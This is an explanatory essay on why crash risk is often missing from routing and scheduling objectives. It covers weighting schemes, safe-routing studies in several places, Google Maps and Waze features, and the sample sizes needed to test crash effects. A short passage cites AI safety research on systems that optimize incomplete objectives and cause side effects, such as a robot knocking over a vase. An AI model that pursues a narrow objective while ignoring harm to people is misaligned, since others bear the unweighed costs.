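# Why risk terms are left out of optimization objectives

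## What a risk term is and how it can be missing

Optimization software scores each option and returns the one with the best score. Companies use it to route delivery vans, schedule drivers and assign warehouse work, and the scoring formula usually counts time, distance or output. Many of these choices also change how likely someone is to get hurt, but the formula often omits that risk or gives it little weight. For instance, *Risk-Aware Navigation Framework for Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Skaug and Nojoumian, 2026) observes that navigation software generally optimizes for travel time. Engineers who train AI systems by trial and error face a similar choice about what the formula should count, because training changes the system's behaviour to raise its score.

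Engineers call such a formula an objective function. The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) defines it as a quantity that "determines if one design is better than another", and lists a bad choice of objective among the field's common mistakes. If the function does not represent what the designer intended, finding its best value more precisely does not help.

### Two routes

Suppose a van has to get from a depot to a customer and the map offers two routes. The figures are invented.

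| Route | Time | Crash probability per trip | Expected harm per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, main road | 20 minutes | 4 in 100,000 | $4 |
| B, back road | 23 minutes | 1 in 100,000 | $1 |

Expected harm is probability times severity. The average crash in this example does $100,000 of harm, counting injuries to everyone involved, so a 4 in 100,000 chance of a crash has an expected harm of $4. Ossenbruggen, in *A Method of Identifying Hazardous Highway Locations*, defines risk this way, as expected loss or damage. Many road-safety writers use "risk" to mean the probability alone, but two roads with the same crash probability have different expected harm if crashes on one happen at twice the speed.

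To estimate a crash probability, analysts divide the number of crashes by exposure, the amount of activity over which the crashes occurred. Each road carried 100,000 van trips, with four crashes on the main road and one on the back road, so the main road's estimate is four times as high. If the main road had carried four times as many vans as the back road, the estimates would be equal. Analysts disagree on the unit of exposure. FHWA's *Chapter 2. Definitions and Concepts*, part of a US Federal Highway Administration study of pedestrian and cyclist safety, lists miles travelled, hours travelled, trips and census population among the measures in use, and attributes the variety partly to which data people could feasibly collect. The trip is the natural unit for a router, since it chooses whole trips. A company with few trips on a road has to borrow a crash probability or estimate one with a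 model. In *Risk-Aware Planning*, Krumm and Horvitz trained a model to estimate crash probability for any road.

When engineers can't measure the quantity they want at all, they use a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for it. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a British civil service manual, gives the example of distance to the nearest trunk road as a proxy for how well connected a site is. The delivery company wants low costs and customers who order again, and it uses driving time as a proxy because minutes are easy to count.

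Time and harm go into one objective like this:

*J* = time + *w* × expected harm

The router returns the route with the lower *J*. The second part of the formula is the risk term, and *w* is its weight: the number of minutes the objective gives up to avoid one dollar of expected harm. Route B has the lower *J* whenever

*w* × (harm of A − harm of B) > time of B − time of A.

With the figures above, the condition becomes 3*w* > 3, so the optimizer chooses route A for any weight below 1 and route B for any weight above 1. Only the differences between the routes affect the comparison.

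*Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (2026) uses a formula of this shape to combine travel time with the traveller's exposure to pollution, with a parameter α that runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0, each road is scored by travel time alone. As α rises, the best route changes, and each route that is best for some α has its own range of values, just as A and B each have their range of *w*.

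### From no term to a full one

An engineer can treat the harm on these two routes in at least five ways.

| Treatment | Rule | Route returned |
|---|---|---|
| No term | *w* = 0 | A (20 against 23) |
| Weight far too small | *w* = 0.00001 minutes per dollar | A (20.00004 against 23.00001) |
| Tie-breaker | Lowest expected harm among routes within 1 minute of the fastest | A |
| Constraint | Fastest route with a crash probability of at most 2 in 100,000 | B |
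| Full term | *w* = 2 minutes per dollar | B (25 against 28) |

An engineer can easily write a weight as absurd as 0.00001 by accident. Suppose the engineer measures harm in crashes instead of converting it to dollars, then gives minutes and crashes an equal weight of 1. That objective treats one crash as equal to one minute, which at $100,000 a crash is equivalent to the weight in the table. Software defaults can make this mistake more likely. In Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, every objective has a weight of 1.0 unless the user sets another, according to the manual page *Multiple Objectives*. The same page warns that a weight smaller than one in a million may leave an objective "effectively ignored", because its contribution can fall below the program's numerical tolerances. A reviewer who searches the code will then find a risk term that has never changed a route.

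A tie-breaker counts only between options that are equal or nearly equal on the main quantity. The program minimizes time first, then minimizes harm among the routes that are no slower. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) handles two goals by finding the best value of the primary goal, holding it there as a limit, and optimizing the secondary goal within that limit. Since exact ties are rare when the main quantity is travel time, the user can loosen the limit. Gurobi gives the example of a first objective whose best value is 100 and a tolerance of 20, so the second pass searches all solutions at 120 or better. The tolerance limits the extra travel time regardless of how much harm that time would prevent. In the van example, a tolerance of one minute rules out route B, which is three minutes slower, and would still rule it out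 if the main road were a hundred times as dangerous.

A constraint puts the limit on the harm instead. Structural engineers routinely work this way. *Engineering Design Optimization* points out that a designer who minimizes the stress in a structure gets a heavy, overdesigned one, and that it is usually better to minimize weight or cost while requiring a sufficient safety factor. For the van, the result depends on where the limit is set. A limit of 2 in 100,000 removes route A. At 5 in 100,000 both routes pass and the van takes the main road as if there were no limit, while at 0.5 in 100,000 no route is left. Further safety has no value once a route is within the limit, but the limit applies however much travel time it adds. If route B took two hours, the van would still take it under the constraint in the table. With the full term and *w* = 2, the van would switch back to route A as soon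 as route B took more than 26 minutes.

Some designers go further and put harm first in strict order, with time as the tie-breaker. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares this with a constraint and a weighted penalty, using an illustrated example in which an unsafe region blocks the way to a target. Strict priority for safety takes the path around the region, and so does a constraint with a limit of zero. The penalty in the example gives a shorter path through the region, as does a constraint with a looser limit. The paper reserves strict priority for goals that nobody may trade against each other, and concedes that such cases may be less common in practice. Road travel doesn't qualify, because every route carries some crash probability, and a router that put harm first would add hours to a trip to avoid one crash in a billion.

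The full term is only as good as its weight. A weight is defended if its author can give reasons for it. If a van and its driver cost the company $30 an hour, a dollar pays for two minutes, so *w* = 2. This estimate need not be exact, because route B is better for any weight above 1. The difference between the routes is small on a single trip but easier to see over a million, where route A brings 40 crashes and route B brings 10. Avoiding those 30 crashes takes 50,000 hours of extra driving, which costs $1.5 million and prevents $3 million of harm. The number of trips does not affect which route is better, since it multiplies both amounts equally.

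The trade-off can be sharper on real road networks. *A Two-Phase Safe Vehicle Routing and Scheduling Problem* (2017) compared delivery plans that minimized distance or travel time with plans from a weighted objective that included crash risk. The safer plans added at most 5.6% to the distance but up to 31% to the travel time, and the fastest plan differed considerably from the safest. Deciding whether the added safety is worth the longer trip requires a weight on crash risk.

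### Zero without a decision

Leaving a quantity out of an objective sets its weight to zero, whether or not anyone chose to do that. *J* = time and *J* = time + 0 × expected harm are the same formula, so an engineer who has never thought about crashes will ship the same router as one who has studied them and decided they don't matter.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that a machine learning objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the others. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. They add that even a tiny advantage on the task can be enough to cause a major disruption. In the van example, a main road one second faster than the back road would win under *w* = 0 at any crash probability. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*,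 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem giving conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective drives overall value arbitrarily low.

Sometimes the engineer meant to count the quantity. *OptArgus* (2026), which studies errors in optimization models written by language models, describes a fault in which the code declares a variable but never uses it in the objective or in any constraint that matters. In its example, a model for rescheduling flights after a disruption defines a variable for whether one flight follows another, but the variable has no effect on the schedule. Someone who sees the variable's name in the code could wrongly assume that the model takes the connection into account. Similarly, a routing team could load a crash probability for every road in the city, show it on a dashboard, and never use it in *J*.

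So the formula alone is poor evidence of what its makers thought. A zero may come from a judgment, an oversight or a coding error, and finding out which means reading design documents and asking the people who were there.

### When leaving it out is reasonable

No objective can list everything, and an omission can be harmless, as when another part of the system already controls the risk. If the company has removed from its map every road with a crash probability above 2 in 100,000, a router that minimizes only time will return route B, and adding the limit to the router would be redundant. *Engineering Design Optimization* states the general rule that engineers can drop a constraint without changing the solution if it is inactive at the optimum, meaning that the best solution is not at the constraint's limit. The book adds that it is difficult to know in advance which constraints will be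 inactive, and elsewhere that an optimizer tends to exploit weaknesses in a formulation. The other control therefore has to work for the options the optimizer will select. A careful driver, for example, may control the risk adequately on a loose schedule but much less well on one with no slack.

Omitting the risk term is also harmless when the options barely differ in risk. If both routes carried $4 of expected harm, the term would add the same amount to each *J*, which never changes which option is best. By the inequality above, with *w* = 2 and a three-minute gap, the term changes the choice only if the routes differ by more than $1.50 of expected harm, or 1.5 crashes per 100,000 trips.

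People also make the opposite mistake. The Government Analysis Function warns that inexperienced analysts give a criterion such as safety a very high weight because it sounds important, even though the worst and best options may be almost equally safe. It recommends swing weighting, which means asking how much the difference between the worst and best options matters. Both the warning and the exception depend on at least a rough comparison of the options, so a team that has never estimated the harm on its routes cannot know that the routes are almost equally harmful.

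The cases to explain, then, are those in which the objective had no defended weight on risk and including one would have changed the choice. The harm may be rare and poorly recorded, it may have no agreed price, people outside the organization may bear it, or managers may reward what they can count. Any of these causes can sound convincing for a single case. A factor counts as an explanation if it is present where designers left risk out and absent where they put it in. If two fleets have equally thin crash records but only one has a risk term, the records cannot be the whole reason, and the difference may be who pays for the crashes. Because causes can combine and few cases are well documented, such comparisons are better at ruling out an explanation than at proving one.

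## Routing cars by crash risk

Researchers have computed safer routes for ordinary cars in Minneapolis, Texas, Athens and Ohio, using crash reports, traffic counts and, in Athens, drone recordings. So a lack of known methods doesn't explain why a team would leave crash risk out of a router for these cars. Krumm and Horvitz, of Microsoft Research, did the Minneapolis work in 2017, and their method is the easiest to follow from raw records to finished route.

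### From crash reports to a route

The city's records included the time and place of 15,401 crashes between January 2013 and June 2015, along with hourly vehicle counts for 939 roads. They did not cover crashes on federal highways, so the researchers left those highways out of the routes.

Calculating a road's crash probability requires knowing how much traffic it carries, but most roads had no traffic count. The researchers trained a model to estimate the hourly traffic on any road from 65 inputs, such as the hour, the number of lanes, the speed limit and the counts on 15 measured roads nearby. On roads whose counts they had held back for testing, the estimates closely matched the real counts (R² = 0.977, where 1 is a perfect fit).

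Next they trained a classifier, a model that sorts examples into classes, to recognize when and where crashes happen. Each example was one road segment during one hour. The 15,401 crashes supplied the positive examples. For the negative examples, the researchers randomly drew an equal number of segment-hours without a reported crash. The classifier used 29 features, including weather, slope, curvature, the angle of the sun and the number of businesses along the road. It sorted 78.4% of the examples correctly, while random guessing would get about half. The estimated traffic count was the most useful feature.

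The classifier's score for a segment, *c*, runs from 0 to 1, but it is not yet the chance that a driver crashes there. Half of the training examples were crashes, whereas in reality almost every road gets through almost every hour without one. The score also applies to all the vehicles on the segment together. Krumm and Horvitz corrected for both:

*p* = ρ × *c* / *v*

Here *v* is the number of vehicles on the segment in that hour, and ρ is a scale factor that makes the predicted crashes across the city add up to the historical average for that hour and weekday. Minneapolis recorded about 0.7 crashes an hour, so ρ is small, and the probabilities for single segments were at most a few in a million. The published equation for ρ mistakenly adds up the probabilities for single vehicles without multiplying each by *v*, which does not give the city's expected crashes. Since ρ is the same for every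 road in a given hour, a wrong value would change the probabilities but not which route is safest.

To get through a route without a crash, a driver has to get through every segment without one. If the segments are independent, the probability of a crash somewhere on the route is

*p*(route) = 1 − ∏(1 − *p_i*),

where ∏ means that the terms for all the segments are multiplied together. With probabilities this small, the result is almost exactly the sum. Twenty segments at 0.5 in a million each give 10 in a million, to within a tiny fraction of a percent. The formula also penalizes long detours. A route whose segments are each half as dangerous is still the more dangerous route if it has more than about twice as many of them.

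For the last step, the search, the researchers used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the best path through a network. Starting from the origin, it records the best total found so far for reaching each junction, and repeatedly extends the path from the unprocessed junction with the best total. The total is usually travel time, found by adding the minutes for each segment. The chances of getting through each segment safely are multiplied instead, but logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the program could use the same search with a running total of log(1 − *p_i*).

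### What the safer routes cost

Krumm and Horvitz picked 100 pairs of start and end points and computed the fastest and safest routes for three different hours of a Tuesday in January 2015. On average, the safest route took 1.69 times as long as the fastest and had 0.53 times the crash probability. The mean probability fell from 8.9 to 4.6 crashes per million trips.

In one example, the fastest route took 11.7 minutes, and the safest took one and a half times as long but had half the crash probability. Few drivers would accept that much extra time, but the safest route is chosen by ignoring time altogether. Another route took 12.2 minutes and cut the crash probability by 34%. The first 30 seconds of extra travel therefore gave about two thirds of the possible reduction in risk, and the rest took more than five further minutes.

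The researchers found such compromises by minimizing a blend of crash probability and driving time, with a parameter that sets the weight of each. They added a scale factor because driving time is hundreds of seconds while a crash probability is around one in 100,000. Without the factor, time dominates at almost every setting of the parameter, which is the units problem described earlier. They imagined an application that shows drivers several routes with their times and crash probabilities and lets them choose, and did not recommend a setting themselves.

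Some of the figures are rough. The driving times came from road lengths and speed limits, with no allowance for turns, traffic lights or congestion, so the extra 30 seconds could be a minute in practice. The crash data did not include severity, so a minor crash counted the same as a fatal one. The analysis also left out federal highways, which are often both fast and safe. Including them might make the fastest and safest routes coincide more often.

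### Texas, Athens and Ohio

Soheil Sohrabi and Dominique Lord compared the shortest and safest routes between five Texas metropolitan areas, on a network of more than 29,000 road segments. They predicted crash risk from road design, lighting, traffic, weather and past crashes. A release from their university, Texas A&M, first reports that a route with an 8% shorter travel time could raise the risk of a crash by 23%. It later gives a different figure for what appears to be the same comparison, the trip from Dallas–Fort Worth to Bryan–College Station in clear weather, where the crash probability "increases to 20%". This presumably means an increase of 20%, since a one in five chance of crashing on that drive is implausible. The difference between trips matters more than this discrepancy. From Austin to Houston, the longer route took 11% more time and lowered the daily probability of a crash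 by only 1%.

Tarek Sayed, Tarek Ghoul and colleagues at the University of British Columbia used near-misses instead of crash records to predict crash risk in real time in central Athens. They identified the near-misses from the position, speed and acceleration of vehicles, which ten drones had recorded on several days. According to UBC's *New algorithm maps safest routes for city drivers*, only 23% of the fastest routes in the area were also the safest. The safest route tended to be 22% safer than the fastest, but the fastest was 11% faster. The area was small, and the estimates depend on near-misses being a good guide to crashes.

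Skaug and Nojoumian used 3.3 million crashes from across Ohio, recorded from January 2013 to February 2025, and tested their router on 56 busy commutes between neighbouring counties. The median increase in travel time was 21 seconds and the median reduction in their risk score was 10.8%, though the two medians need not describe the same commute. The reductions varied widely: at least a quarter of the commutes had none, and another quarter had reductions of 45% or more. The safer route was also shorter on 19 of the 56 commutes.

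The table converts the results to a common form, with the fastest or default route as the baseline.

| Place | Measure of risk | Extra time on the safer route | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | Crash probability per trip | 69% | 47% |
| Texas (Dallas–Fort Worth to Bryan–College Station) | Predicted crash risk | About 9% | 17–19% |
| Athens | Risk predicted from near-misses | 11–12% | 22% |
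| Ohio | Average percentile of the roads used | 21 seconds (median) | 10.8% (median) |

Each row of the last column measures something different, so the column can't be used to rank the methods. It does show that, in all four places, a safer route than the default is often available. How much longer the safer route takes depends on the trip, so a rule such as "accept 5% more time" would improve safety a lot on some trips and almost not at all on others.

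All four reductions are probably too large. The researchers judged the routes by the same kind of estimates they had used to choose them, and a search for the lowest estimated risk will pick out roads where the estimate is too low along with roads that are safe. The reductions are predicted, not measured by counting crashes among drivers who took one route or the other. With crash probabilities of a few in a million, such a count would take millions of trips.

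### What the Ohio score measures

The Ohio figure needs more care than the others, because a 10.8% lower score doesn't mean a 10.8% lower chance of a crash.

Skaug and Nojoumian divided the crashes on each road segment by the vehicle miles driven there, then scored the segment by the percentile of this crash rate among roads of the same type. A motorway segment with a score of 0.75 has a higher crash rate than three quarters of the motorway segments in Ohio. The router divides the segment's normal cost by 1 − *k* × score, where *k* sets how strongly risk counts. With *k* = 1, a score of 0.5 doubles the cost and a score of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

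Percentile scores preserve the order of the roads but not the size of the differences between them. If the crash rates of most motorway segments were nearly equal, the scores would still spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the router would make long detours for tiny reductions in crash risk.

Ranking roads within each type also hides the differences between types. In the Ohio data, a motorway segment at the 75th percentile has a crash rate of 3,904 on the paper's scale, while the median "unclassified" road, a category of minor public roads, has a rate of 6,462. The motorway segment scores 0.75 and the minor road 0.5. With *k* = 1, the router therefore multiplies the motorway's normal weight by four and the minor road's by only two, although the minor road has the higher crash rate. The researchers chose this method to keep differences between road types from swamping those within each type, but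 a driver choosing between a motorway and a minor road needs to know how the types differ.

The paper gives these rates as crashes per million vehicle miles, which cannot be right. Its motorway average of 5,286 would be one crash every 190 miles. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, found average rates of about 2 to 8 per million miles on different types of road in California and Virginia. The Ohio study period was roughly 4,400 days, and dividing the averages for the main road types by that number gives between 1 and 7, so the table's figures may be missing this division. An error that multiplies every rate by the same number would leave the percentiles unchanged.

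Another discrepancy could affect the routes. If the program ranked each segment only against others of its own type, the median score of every type would be about 0.5. But the medians Skaug and Nojoumian publish run from 0.06 for the ramps of secondary roads to 0.81 for unclassified roads, and they rise in the same order as the median crash rates, as they would if all the roads were ranked together. The router may therefore have taken account of differences between road types, contrary to the paper's definition.

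For about 95% of the network, the researchers had no measured risk value and used the median for the road's type, so any two unmeasured residential streets get the same value. The risk values may also leave out crash severity. The paper calculates a crash rate weighted by the cost of injuries, but its percentile formula uses the unweighted rate.

Finally, a route's score is an average over its length, not a total. A detour along safe roads lowers the average even if the extra miles lead to more crashes, and the Minneapolis formula would have counted those crashes. The median detour in Ohio was 35 metres, so this matters little for a typical commute there, but the longest detour was over six kilometres. The Ohio results are good evidence that a router can find roads with better crash records without adding much travel time, but they don't show how many crashes it would prevent.

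### What Google and Waze do

In May 2021 Google announced that Google Maps would identify which of the fastest routes for a trip had the lowest chance of hard braking. It would recommend that route if the estimated time of arrival "is the same or the difference is minimal". Hard braking is a surrogate safety measure, a frequent event used as a proxy for rare crashes. Li and colleagues later confirmed that road segments with more hard braking tend to have higher crash rates.

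Dicker (2021) explained in *A smoother ride and a more detailed Map thanks to AI* that a phone's sensors can register a sharp deceleration when the car brakes hard, but also when someone drops the phone or tosses it into a cupholder. Google therefore also trained its models on a smaller but much more accurate set of data from trips in which the app ran on the car's own display. The company expected the routing change to eliminate 100 million hard-braking events a year but did not give the total, so it is hard to tell whether that is a large share. Virginia Tech, whose research Google had drawn on, described the feature in *Driver safety at forefront of VTTI research on hard-braking* (August 2021) as rerouting drivers around places where they tend to slam on the brakes.

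Under the rule Google announced, crash risk is only a tie-breaker between routes whose travel times differ minimally. Google did not define "minimal", so the Minneapolis compromise, which adds 30 seconds to the trip and reduces crash risk by 34%, might or might not qualify.

Google handled fuel differently in the same year. Glasgow (2021), in *Redefining what a map can be with new information and AI*, wrote that Maps would default to the route with the lowest carbon footprint when it took about as long as the fastest. This default is also a tie-breaker, but if the greener route was much slower, the app would show how the emissions compared and let the driver choose. According to Google's *3 new ways to navigate more sustainably with Maps*, the version launched in the United States later that year displayed the most fuel-efficient route beside the fastest one, with the fuel saving and the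 difference in arrival time, so a driver could choose to give up five minutes to save fuel. The hard-braking announcement described no such comparison. By April 2025, Arora and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Introducing Mobility AI*, estimated that the fuel-efficient routes had helped avoid 2.9 million metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions in the United States.

One company built both features for the same app in the same year. Neither a general reluctance to show drivers a slower route nor the difficulty of designing the screen can explain the difference.

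The safety benefit on a single trip is small, which may partly explain why route planners leave out crash risk. A fuel-efficient route saves the driver money on every trip. The safest Minneapolis routes prevented 4.3 crashes per million trips, so a driver who gave up the extra time on 500 such trips a year would avoid one crash in about 465 years and would hardly notice the benefit. If a navigation company's users made a billion such trips, they would have 4,300 fewer crashes.

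Legal risk may matter too. Skaug and Nojoumian point out that product liability rules remain undefined for navigation services that make explicit safety recommendations. A company that labels a route "safest" risks a lawsuit if someone crashes on it, but it makes no such recommendation when it quietly prefers the smoother of two equally fast routes. This is a guess about motives, and Google has not given it as a reason.

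Lack of demand is a weaker explanation. The Ohio researchers cite an experiment by Stefan Flügel and colleagues in which about 37% of the drivers surveyed always chose the safest option, whatever its other features. People give up time more readily in a survey than on a real trip, but some of them would probably use a safer route if an app offered it. However, Sohrabi told Texas A&M that letting users choose the route could have unfair consequences, because crashes also affect other people on the road.

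Google's more recent work with hard-braking data is aimed mainly at the people who run the roads. In January 2026, Arora and Li announced in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* that Google was preparing to provide the data to transportation agencies, which could use it to find dangerous places and adjust signals, signs or merge lanes. Li and colleagues mention safer route recommendations only as a potential use. A road agency can fix a bad merge for everyone who drives through it, including people who don't use Google Maps, so this may well prevent more crashes than rerouting would. But it doesn't change the app's objective. Neither does a September 2026 update, reported by Gangwar in *New Google Maps update could save you from a stop sign violation*, that makes upcoming stop signs and traffic lights easier to see on a car's display.

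In November 2023, Waze, which Google also owns, began showing drivers a "history of crashes" message before they reach an accident-prone stretch of road (Fortune, 2023). The alerts are based on past crash reports from users and information about the route, such as typical traffic and the type of road. Waze describes them only as alerts and does not mention changing the route. *Get alerts on roads with a history of crashes*, a Waze help page, says that the alerts do not distinguish between major and minor crashes and may not appear on roads that a user drives often. Hiding them there avoids repeating what drivers already know, but commuters drive most of their miles on familiar roads. When an alert does appear, the driver has usually already committed to the route.

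### The algorithm is not the obstacle

Dijkstra's algorithm works as well with crash probabilities as with travel times. In Ohio, Skaug and Nojoumian put their risk scores into GraphHopper, a free routing program, which then took an average of 3.5 milliseconds per route, the same as the standard version. They had to turn off some of the features that speed up its searches, which might make it slower on trips longer than the commutes they tested. Most earlier research on routing by risk concerned trucks with hazardous cargo, but He and Qin (2018), in *Incorporating a Safety Index into Pathfinding*, combined travel time with a hazard index for ordinary travellers. They based the index on how hard a driver would have to brake to avoid a crash, relative to the hardest braking possible.

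Data are a more serious problem. *Towards Better Driver Safety* (2020) observes that such routing systems work only where road safety information exists, and that reliable information is very scarce. The Ohio researchers, for example, had to fill in 95% of the network. A small delivery company could reasonably give up for lack of data, but this explanation is less convincing for Google, which had enough hard-braking data in 2021 to rank fast routes by it. If the estimates are good enough to choose between two equally fast routes, they also contain some information about two routes that differ by a minute. Trading more time for safety requires more accurate estimates, since an error now delays the driver, but above all it requires a weight that sets how many minutes a crash is worth. Google doesn't have to choose that weight if it uses risk only to break ties.

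### Sending everyone down the safe road

Navigation companies have a better argument for caution. The four studies estimated the risk to one driver who changes route while everyone else keeps the same route. If an app with millions of users sent them all down the safer road, that road might not stay safe.

The two roads from the van example show how this could happen. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each road carries 100,000 trips, with a crash probability of 4 in 100,000 on the main road and 1 in 100,000 on the back road. An app then moves half of the main road's trips to the back road, and the main road's crash probability stays the same.

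| Situation | Crashes on main road | Crashes on back road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rerouting | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After, back road's risk unchanged | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| After, back road's risk doubles | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In the last row, rerouting prevents no crashes overall. Every driver who switched is better off, with a risk of 2 in 100,000 instead of 4. But the 100,000 drivers who were already on the back road now face twice their old risk, which cancels the gain. If the back road's risk more than doubled, the app would increase total crashes, even though it would correctly show each user that the back road was safer. To avoid this, a router that serves many drivers has to count the risk each additional car adds for everyone else on the road, as well as the risk to that car.

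Krumm and Horvitz recognised this problem and wrote that anyone giving such directions to whole populations of drivers would have to monitor the effect of heavier use on particular roads. Their own model is vulnerable to it because its most important feature was the traffic count, which changes when a router moves traffic. Skaug and Nojoumian propose estimating the risks, predicting how drivers will respond, and re-estimating the risks with the new traffic until the results settle. They also suggest a penalty for roads loaded beyond their capacity and restrictions near schools at certain hours. They have not built these, but their safer routes are only 369 metres longer on average, which in their view suggests that the router avoids cutting through residential neighbourhoods. Average length is poor evidence for that, since a shortcut past a school can be very short.

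Companies can test mass rerouting, which could show how much crash risk rises with traffic on real back roads. Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, reported on a six-month trial in which Google steered drivers away from 100 congested road segments in ten American cities and onto roads of a similar class with equal travel times. Speeds rose by 2%, travel times fell by 0.7%, and the researchers estimated a potential saving of about 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide per city. The reported results did not include crashes.

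The objection also applies to routing by time. An app that sends thousands of cars down a back road to save each a minute raises the risk there in the same way, and its objective gives that harm no weight. The objection is therefore a reason to monitor the roads that receive the traffic, whatever the router minimizes. It matters little for a single delivery company, which has too few vans to change the traffic on most roads. Six months may be too short to detect a change in crashes on 100 road segments, but Google's app already detects hard braking, so Google could compare how often it happens on the old and new roads.

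## Why crashes are harder to measure than minutes

A delivery company can run an A/B test to find out whether a new router is better. It randomly assigns each trip to the old or the new version and compares the two groups. Comparing trip times may give an answer within days, but comparing crashes could take many years.

### Two sample sizes

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formulas. For a quantity such as travel time, the number of trips needed in each group is

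*n* = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much trips differ from one another, and δ is the difference the company wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, which is the chance that the company will see a difference when the two routers are equally fast. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ.

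Suppose the average trip takes 13 minutes with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the new router saves 1%, or about 8 seconds. Then δ is 0.13 minutes and *n* is about 23,000. The 13-minute average is realistic, since the fastest Minneapolis routes that Krumm and Horvitz computed averaged 13.14 minutes. They did not publish the spread of trip times, so the standard deviation is an assumption. If it were 10 minutes, *n* would be about 93,000.

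A trip either ends in a crash or doesn't, so the formula for crashes uses a probability in place of the standard deviation:

*n* = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where *p* is the average of the two groups' crash probabilities. Suppose the old router has 1 crash per 100,000 trips and the new one has 10% fewer. Then *p* is 0.95 per 100,000, δ is 0.1 per 100,000, and *n* is about 149 million. That is more than 6,000 times as many trips as the travel-time test needs, to detect a change that is ten times larger in proportion. A 1% fall in crashes would take about 15.6 billion trips per group.

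The last column of the table assumes that the company makes 10,000 trips a day and uses all of them for the test.

| Measure | Change to detect | Trips per group | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 1% | 23,000 | 5 days |
| Crashes | Doubling | 2.4 million | 15 months |
| Crashes | 10% fall | 149 million | 82 years |

Almost all the information in such a test comes from the crashes. The 149 million trips with the old router would include about 1,490 crashes, and those with the new one about 1,340. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) found the same result in simulations of several statistical tests. Adding ordinary cases without adding rare events did not improve the tests' power, but with 500 rare events every test had a power of 1.

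A safer system therefore takes longer to test. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a paper on safety testing for self-driving vehicles, gives a formula for how many samples testers need to estimate a small failure probability. The formula gives 200 million samples for estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% with 95% confidence. It is cautious, so fewer samples would usually be enough, but the number still grows tenfold if engineers make the vehicle ten times safer.

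The formulas for both tests treat trips as independent, which they are not if the same drivers make many of them. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment that needed four weeks instead of the standard formula's one, once they allowed for repeated visits by the same users. This correction would probably affect the travel-time test far more than the crash test, because a driver who covers the same district every day has similar trip times, while hardly any driver crashes twice during a test. Even if the travel-time test needed ten times as many trips, the crash test would still be more than 600 times as large.

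### What a short experiment misses

Suppose the new router saves 1% of travel time but raises the crash probability by 10%, from 1 to 1.1 per 100,000 trips. After five days the company has good evidence that trips are faster. The expected number of crashes in the two groups together is about 0.5, so the company has most likely seen none. Even if the new router had doubled the crash probability, there would be about a 50% chance of no crashes in the test. The company can conclude with 95% confidence from 23,000 trips without a crash only that the probability is below about 13 per 100,000, thirteen times the normal rate.

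An increase in crash risk that is too small for the company to detect may still matter more than the time saved. In the example of the two routes, a van and its driver cost $30 an hour and the average crash does $100,000 of harm. At those prices, the time saved is worth 6.5 cents a trip and the added crash risk costs 10 cents. A company that decides by the five-day test will correctly find that the new router saves time, and will adopt it.

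The extra crashes may not be noticeable after the launch either. With 10,000 trips a day, the yearly total would rise from about 37 to about 40, while chance alone typically moves it up or down by about six. Ten such changes in a row would raise the company's crash rate 2.6-fold, and someone would surely notice. But each change would have done well in its own test, and the company would find it very hard to work out which ones to reverse.

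Companies also have a reason to prefer measures that give quick results. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) describes a way to construct such measures. The constructed measures reached the same statistical confidence as the business's main measure of success with as little as an eighth of the samples, so the business could run shorter tests or involve fewer users. Using a quick measure is sensible as long as it moves in the same direction as the goal. But a team that ranked its candidate measures by how few samples they need would put the crash count last.

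A team can still include risk in its objective, because a router doesn't need a crash estimate from the company's own experiment. Krumm and Horvitz took theirs from city records. An experiment to confirm that their safest routes roughly halve the crash probability would have needed about 5.7 million trips per group. Using existing records avoids that experiment, but the estimates then depend on the quality of the records.

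### Faults in crash and traffic records

Even a complete record contains few crashes for most roads. In the example of the two routes, the main road had four crashes and the back road had one, over the same number of trips. If the two roads were equally dangerous, five crashes would still split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time by chance. In ten years of California crash data, the local road segments that Li and colleagues analysed averaged about four crashes each. By the time a segment has enough crashes for a reliable estimate, the road or its traffic may have changed.

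Police crash reports primarily serve civil claims and official statistics, and researchers use them for lack of an alternative (Imprialou and Quddus, *Crash data quality for road safety research*). NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes*, completed in 2010, estimated that about 30% of crashes in the United States go unreported. Most of these damaged only property. Britain's police database leaves out damage-only crashes, which make up an estimated 94% of the total.

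Crashes are more likely to go unreported on some roads than on others, which distorts comparisons between roads. Imprialou and Quddus report that injuries to cyclists and motorcyclists are the most likely to go unrecorded, so a street with many cyclists will look safer than it is. A router that relied on these records would tend to send vans down it. If every road lost the same share of reports, the same roads would still look safer, and the test would only need more trips. With 30% of crashes unreported, the 149 million trips per group would become about 213 million.

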